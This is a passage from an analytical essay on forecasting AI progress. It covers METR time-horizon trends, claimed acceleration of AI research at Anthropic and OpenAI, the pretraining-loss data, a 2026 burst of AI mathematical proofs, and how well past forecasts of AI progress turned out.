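Two re-analyses reach different conclusions about how far to trust these figures. METR treats the time people need for each task as exact, although some estimates rest on very few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. For example, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

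In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. A small gain in ability can therefore move a model's time horizon quickly through that range, so progress would seem to speed up as models enter the range and slow down as they leave it. This may exaggerate some of the acceleration in time horizons, but it can't explain a break in the ECI or the mathematics index, which don't use human working time.

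The speed-up may also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. If a company starts by using 2% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining and raises that to 100%, reinforcement learning compute grows by a factor fifty times larger than pretraining compute does. After that, the two can only grow together. On this view, the speed-up would be a one-time jump spread over several models rather than a break in the trend, and it would move the old trend forward by less than a year.

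### The forecast of a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve as well as an exponential one. The two are hard to tell apart early on. For example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 might start at 1.8 and reach 4.7, 11.9, 26.9, 50 and 73.1 over the next five years. Its yearly growth factors would be 2.6, 2.5, 2.3, 1.9 and 1.5. The value still nearly doubles in the year it reaches half the ceiling, and a few noisy measurements could easily hide the slowdown.

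Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Suppose one curve misses a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes and another misses a 2-minute horizon by 2 minutes. After squaring, the first error counts a hundred times as much, although it is 12.5% of the true value and the second is 100%. A curve fitted to the raw horizons can therefore score very well by matching the latest few models and ignoring earlier ones. They also tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and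 had nothing comparable to Epoch AI's predictions.

The more interesting part of the paper is a model in which progress comes from two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several such curves, with midpoints spaced evenly in time, grows roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its midpoint. A long exponential trend can therefore come from a series of inventions whose gains each level off, and it continues only if new inventions keep arriving. The group's projection stayed close to METR's trend line until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

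The plateau that Ge and colleagues predicted hasn't appeared. METR's update of 20 November 2026 extended its tests with much longer tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Ge and colleagues had predicted a plateau only in the absence of another breakthrough, and said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. Even so, relying on their curve to delay safeguards in mid-2026 would have been a mistake. Base ability had been nearly flat in OpenAI's pretraining data but didn't stay flat, which may explain the error.

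### Anthropic since October 2025

The next break occurred at one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used interviews and internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its main published measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. By his account, METR found that abilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR judged that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

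Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A published graph shows the doubling, but the claim about its cause depends mostly on METR's judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster algorithms would have to improve for AI to double the growth of effective compute. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale its growth is the sum of the growth in each. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four without faster growth in compute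 requires three units from algorithms, or three times the old rate. If algorithms used to contribute two units and compute one, doubling the total from three to six requires five units from algorithms, or 2.5 times the old rate. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times the old rate.

Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much work. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that the multiple today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are rough, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

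*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, explains the same trend without assuming that AI assistance sped up progress. The argument, added after METR's report appeared, breaks down the industry's ECI record by company. The industry's trend became about twice as steep in 2024 only because OpenAI's did, and OpenAI led the field for a while. Anthropic's public models kept their earlier pace in 2024, then improved about twice as fast from late 2025 and caught up. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning, the leading edge should be advancing about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up only once. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

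That is a good explanation of the graph, because the same cause had already produced a similar break elsewhere. Two points count against it but don't rule it out. It requires the large-scale training to have come months after February 2025, when Anthropic began selling a model with a reasoning mode. It also conflicts with METR's judgement about the cause, which METR formed after seeing evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see.

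In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump at Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more capable family of Anthropic models. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one fits quite well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, suggests the jump may be temporary if Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with more compute than the trend implied. By AI Impacts' formula, more than eight months of progress in two is a discontinuity of about half a year, which is half of a twelve-month safety buffer.

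dprkay also lists causes that have little to do with AI assistance. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring as a major reason for faster progress, and another preferred an explanation that Anthropic had removed and that METR labelled a non-AI factor.

OpenAI's figures give some reason for doubt. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, notes that token use by OpenAI's researchers had risen about tenfold since July and that code per contributor had also risen steeply, but that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 argues that if AI were doubling progress at Anthropic, a large effect should also be visible at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. The number of experiments alone doesn't refute Cotra's estimate, which assumes fixed computing power for experiments, but it does mean that most of the gain would have to come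 from choosing better experiments rather than running more.

A later data point fits a steady but faster pace. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) compares an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 186.3 on the AECI with the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. dprkay gives METR's recent trend as 29 points a year, so the 6.9-point gap equals about twelve weeks of progress. A commenter replying to Lifland points out that this is on trend. If AI assistance were compounding quickly, scores should soon rise above the trend line, but one model over a few weeks is too little evidence to rule that out.

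### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses of 13 of these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR's estimates of the speed-up range from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

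At those rates, the loss fell by less than 0.09 in the four years before the bend and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. A drop of 0.12 would have taken more than five years at the old rate. If one model had produced the whole drop, the discontinuity would have been about four and a half years, which is below AI Impacts' cut-off but far more than a twelve-month safety buffer allows for.

Part of the bend could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into the pieces a model predicts. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and the published figures may not correct for the change. For example, a model with a total loss of 250 on a passage of 250 pieces has a loss of 1.0 per piece. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 225 longer pieces, an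 equally good model has a loss of 1.11 per piece. If the figures are uncorrected, the change would have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early trend look too flat.

If a mistake like this meant that the loss had really been falling by 0.044 a year, twice the measured rate, the acceleration would be about 3.5-fold instead of 7.1-fold. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 can't make the loss fall faster in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact for other reasons, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break, which would require a large error in the same direction for several models in a row.

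A simpler explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog of research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI then had unused research and computing power that it could apply in a few quick steps. The next major model followed five to six months later, while outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. That left enough time for ordinary human research to produce the whole improvement. gw thinks this should be the default explanation unless there is evidence against it.

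The published figures fit gw's account well. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so some of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached with an older, larger model. Since 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of a little over 0.04 a year. If that is OpenAI's normal rate, the flat years were unusually slow, and the steep fall will end once OpenAI has made up for them.

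The remaining possibility is that research itself has become faster, perhaps with AI's help. Mowshowitz thinks the new data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more cautious about timing. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027. If AI had already caused most of the sevenfold acceleration, Pachocki would probably have dated the burst to 2026.

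Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by its chief science officer. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies measured loss on different text, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The difference in shape still supports gw, because a company that hadn't neglected pretraining should have a smaller backlog and therefore a weaker break in its curve. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened.

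### Why the indices stayed on trend

According to METR, neither the ECI nor its own combined index, the METR Capability Index (MCI), shows a break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, although one would expect a sudden large improvement in text prediction to raise benchmark scores sharply too. Techkoll describes a possible explanation in a METR note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as the long reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the base model is no better at predicting text. The note is a hypothesis, and METR says that such notes get less review than its full reports.

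Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan says more generally that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable.

The two trends could diverge. Suppose, for illustration, that an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2024 and 2025, better base models contribute 2 points a year and better use of output contributes 13. In 2026, base models contribute 10 and better use of output 5. The trend in loss would break sharply in 2026, while the index kept rising in a straight line. Ge and colleagues' model has the same structure, with one technology speeding up as another slows.

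The smoothness of an index can therefore be partly a coincidence. If both contributions had grown at their faster rates in 2026, the index in this example would have risen by 23 points instead of 15. A straight line on a graph doesn't show whether the contributions behind it will keep offsetting each other, so forecasters should track them separately. A company that watched only pretraining loss would have missed most of the gain from reasoning in 2024, while the ECI alone would have shown nothing unusual in early 2026.

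The industry's ECI trend shows no break, which is consistent with METR's findings about Anthropic. In nostalgebraist's reading, the leading edge kept the same slope because Anthropic caught up with it just as Anthropic's own trend steepened. Anthropic's models were still improving somewhat faster than OpenAI's. If that continues, the industry's trend will steepen later too.

### Proofs in mathematics in autumn 2026

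Steady gains on an index can also produce sudden changes in what people notice, as happened with chess. In autumn 2026, AI models began to settle famous open problems in mathematics in quick succession. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to gw, the model that settled it was probably OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining. Another was the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which held that any smooth four-dimensional shape with the overall form of a sphere can be smoothly reshaped into the ordinary sphere. Techkoll reported on 5 December that an OpenAI model had disproved it.

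Results like these can arrive in a burst even if ability rises along a straight line. Mathematicians can check a proof, often with a computer's help, so a model may fail almost every time and still succeed overall. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts at a problem, the figures are as follows:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one proof in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% |
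| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 1% | over 99.9% |

Under Ho and colleagues' S-shaped formula, with α at 1, each row is about 2.3 units of ability above the previous one. The steps are equal, but two of them are enough to take the problem from probably out of reach to almost certainly solved. If many famous problems are about equally hard for AI, it will solve them at about the same time. An ordinary benchmark gives little warning, because models with a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will both score zero on a test with one attempt per problem.

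It is less certain that this happened in 2026, because two other explanations also fit. The burst may reflect a real acceleration that does not show in the indices, since the models behind the proofs came after OpenAI's loss had begun to fall quickly. Lorica notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in mathematics. Companies may also have decided to use much more computing power on famous problems. In the table, raising the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 has nearly the same effect as moving down a row, with no change in the model. The burst would then resemble the *Great Eastern*, which was ahead of its time because someone chose to pay for it.

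A count of discoveries over time would help to separate these explanations. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate, but they did so in August, before the autumn's proofs. Such counts also reflect effort as well as ability. A cleaner test would give each new model the same list of unsolved problems and the same number of attempts. An abrupt rise in solutions while the ECI stayed on its trend line would show that a steady index is compatible with a sudden change in results.

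The burst shows why a capability threshold can't rely on an index alone. The ECI and MCI stayed on trend in 2026, yet several major mathematical results appeared within months. AI could also suddenly improve at dangerous tasks that a computer can check, such as breaking into a particular system, while the indices stay on trend, especially if an attacker can make thousands of attempts. Tasks without a quick check, such as developing a biological weapon, offer fewer chances to fail and try again.

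### What a few more models could settle

The evidence is good enough to reject a single straight-line trend since 2023 on most of these measures, but much weaker on what pattern fits instead. OpenAI's curve has 13 points and Ge and colleagues' has 15, while even a line with one bend has four adjustable features: its starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. Only a few AI models determine the newer slope, and most of those come from a single company.

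Some of the disagreements should end soon. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, it will drop by about 0.08 in the next six months. If gw is right and the backlog is used up, it should drop by only about 0.02. The difference between these predictions is more than half of all the progress from 2022 to 2025, so one new generation of models could decide between them. A return to the slower rate would mean that the 2026 change was a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in the trend.

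The shape of Anthropic's trend will take longer to establish. METR's recent slope is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 14.5. If dprkay is right that there was a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, the present rate is about 24. After six months, the predictions from these two rates would differ by less than three points. dprkay infers that versions of the same Anthropic model have differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, and the error bars on the graph are large, so it could easily take more than a year to tell the two shapes apart. That is longer than the nine-month lead time in the earlier example.

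More scores will help even less in identifying the cause of the acceleration, since both a late start on reasoning and assistance from AI can double a slope. After the doubling, the rate should hold steady if the cause is the late start on reasoning, but keep rising if it is compounding help from AI. Anthropic could settle more of this question by publishing what it removed from METR's report than by releasing another model.

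Better tests will also matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming harder. METR had to add much longer tasks to keep up with current models. Longer tasks take more time to write and more expert hours to calibrate, so each new point on the time horizon graph will take more work than the last.

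## How past forecasts of AI progress fared

Many older forecasts of AI progress have now reached their target dates, but a forecast can be scored only if it has a clear question, a date, a stated number or probability, and an outcome that people agree on. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Of those that exist, more underestimated the pace of progress than overestimated it, and only some of the errors came from sudden jumps.

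### Mathematics

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest with prizes for forecasting AI benchmark scores. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best published score at the time was about 7%, and the forecasters' combined estimate for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%. The best score by that date was 50.3%, achieved by Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text.

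Google announced Minerva on the last day that counted for the forecast. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too optimistic. Part of the gain came from having Minerva write many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one, which raised its score from about 34% with one answer per problem to 50.3%.

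The forecasters were more accurate on MMLU, where they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated how well image-recognition models would perform on deliberately altered pictures, expecting 70.4% when the best result was 66.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Some participants were superforecasters, people with exceptional records on geopolitical questions, and others were experts in the subjects concerned. In 2025 the institute looked up the probabilities that each group had given to what AI actually achieved by the middle of that year:

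| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored enough points for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The errors on the four questions aren't independent, because anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to be wrong on all of them.

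The institute's more recent panel, LEAP, also underestimated the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts that Todd and other panel members had made since August 2025. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel also expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked on track in October.

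Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. For the growth rates in time horizons given earlier, 3.3-fold and tenfold a year, the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is about 5.7-fold. This hedge was sensible but bound to be wrong whichever trend continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

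The largest error was about original research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, partly because of a belief that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new insights. A perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because it was about what those scores indicate about AI's ability to do original research.

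### Predictions for the end of 2025

One-year forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were the benchmark results:

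| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast's near-perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because many respondents only had to predict what would happen after a jump in the best score. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised that score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the figures they showed respondents several weeks after the survey opened.

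The median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and suspects two causes. Some respondents called the benchmark hard but didn't look at its trend, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would attract scrutiny.

Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, which is more directly relevant to safety policy. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill.

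Respondents predicted benchmark scores fairly well but underestimated biological and similar risks, which is the error that matters most for capability thresholds. Many doubted that models could invent truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also included giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

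The survey respondents' largest numerical error was in forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but even with the right one, the growth of two to three times a year that many of them assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion.

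### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some people expected a jump in 2025 that didn't happen. At the start of that year, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found the arguments for very fast AI progress that year reasonably compelling. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which is well suited to programming. On this view, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jump.

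METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, at about two and a quarter hours. Reaching eight hours would have taken another 1.8 doublings, or about a year at the long-run rate of one doubling every 210 days. The doubling time in 2025 had been about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. Greenblatt noted that the data would also fit a single bump from o3 followed by a return to something near the older rate.

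Greenblatt had called the very fast year plausible but hadn't published a probability for it, so nobody can score that view exactly. In the revised forecasts, Greenblatt lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research from 25% to 15% by the start of 2029 and from 50% to 45% by the start of 2033, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. By the following April, other forecasters put the current doubling time at about 120 to 140 days. If they were right, Greenblatt had reacted too strongly to the missing jump.

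*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. It described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked its numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

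One of the scenario's worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified. It had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is scored. The group's published graph contained an error, and the actual time horizon advanced at 0.66 times the pace shown. Against a central path from the model the group had meant to plot, it advanced 1.04 times as fast. Todd adds that *AI 2027* showed what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast, so they should have expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

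### The AI Futures Project's miss in 2026

The same group then made a large error in the opposite direction. It has publicly revised its dates several times. Its December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

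Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts back towards earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported on 16 August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates had hardly changed and that better evidence and modelling had made them somewhat more confident.

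Less than three months later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the speed-up due to AI at 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November 2026.

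The update puts this speed-up about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had listed AI's help with research among the quantities progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted. So the December model's revision to the assumption that mattered most here was in the wrong direction.

The size of the group's error depends on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check, unlike a medal or a benchmark score, which anyone can look up. The low end of METR's range is a 1.3-fold acceleration. If AI had caused the same share of that acceleration, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.2-fold, a much smaller surprise.

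The authors don't yet know why their model failed. They considered whether its input values or its structure were wrong, but called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could speed up its own development, was surprised too. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he suggests that AI may be more helpful with coding than expected, or better at research itself, but he leaves other causes open.

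Steady exponential growth could explain the error without a sudden jump. In one version of their new forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that the speed-up was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. AI's contribution, the part above 1, would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5 in six months. This growth would have been hard to see while the contribution was still small.

The new dates are much earlier. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A developer that had used Kokotajlo's August forecast to plan safeguards for the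 end of 2028 would have lost, within three months, a year or more of the preparation time it expected.

Forecasters may again be overcorrecting. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating too quickly, because METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, and AI that is superhuman at research could still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, and thinks many forecasters were overdue to move their dates earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

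### When extrapolation worked

Several forecasts succeeded by extending trends. In Bio Anchors, a long-range forecast from 2020, Cotra predicted how much computing power AI developers would use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast was close on developers' spending and the price of computation, so it roughly anticipated the huge investment in data centres.

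Cotra's forecast underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. It assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, while the later estimate is 200%. Over five years, 30% a year gives a gain of 3.7 times and 200% a year gives 243 times, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of about 65. A wrong growth rate can produce an error of that size without any sudden jump. Cotra warned at the time that the 30% figure was based on very little research.

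The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* also held up, according to Nardo (2026) in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. They included chatbots that write notes to themselves, AI agents, and about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run in 2024. Most of the scenario's political and cultural predictions did not hold up. Nardo thinks the technical predictions succeeded because Kokotajlo took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when they led to strange conclusions.

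Ho and colleagues tested extrapolation more directly, using the method behind the ECI. They found that a forecast made in September 2024, the month OpenAI released its first reasoning model, would have slightly underestimated later progress. A straight-line forecast would therefore have been usable even across the trend break, at least for the short period that followed.

A small error on their scale can be large in practical terms. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.1 units is only about two months of progress, but it corresponds to a time horizon about 45% longer. Errors also grow as forecasts reach further ahead. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That range is too wide for a developer to use in deciding when to start a safeguard with a nine-month lead time,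 and it doesn't allow for another trend break.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models might one day predict discoveries better than people can, but early results are poor. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models which technical approach would succeed, whether a given advance would happen by a certain date, and when it would become public.

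The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right approach from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It scored 49% on predicting whether an advance would happen. No model scored above 53% on that task, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late, and only 15% of them fell within three months of the actual date.

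One example concerned a method for making opioid painkillers more effective without also increasing their effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted that the method would be shown to work in mice in November 2029, but that result had come out in December 2025.

Two features of the test may make the models look worse at forecasting than they are. The date questions covered only advances that had happened by March 2026, so any prediction that one would take much longer was bound to be too late. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on whether advances had happened, even for those from before its training data ended. Questions about such narrow findings may be too hard for the test to isolate forecasting skill.

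The contrast between predicting the approach and predicting the date is more convincing. Llama 3.3 was the worst of the six models at choosing the approach, with 43%, but the best at predicting dates. There was a similar gap in 1934, when Landau and Szilard knew what kind of nuclear reaction to look for but could not tell when anyone would find one.

### Vague questions and changing measures

Some forecasts fail or can't be scored because of problems with the question. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so nobody could resolve the forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Rewording a definition without changing its meaning can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

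Anthropic's forecast may be similarly hard to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 prediction that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI models have since solved famous problems in mathematics, but people could argue for years about whether they have met that standard in most other fields.

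A nearly saturated benchmark hides how much forecasters underestimate progress. Once the best score is 94%, as on FrontierMath, even a forecast of no further progress can be at most six points too low. Forecasts near the top of the scale can also be too high for reasons that have little to do with ability. Many respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach 90%, which they took to be its practical ceiling, but scores stopped at about 81%. Epoch AI estimates that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions are faulty and doubts that this explains why scores stopped there.

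In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found the public data inadequate and audited it instead. Of 62 AI systems, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon. A forecaster who wants to predict ability from compute therefore has very few systems to work with, and they aren't a random sample.

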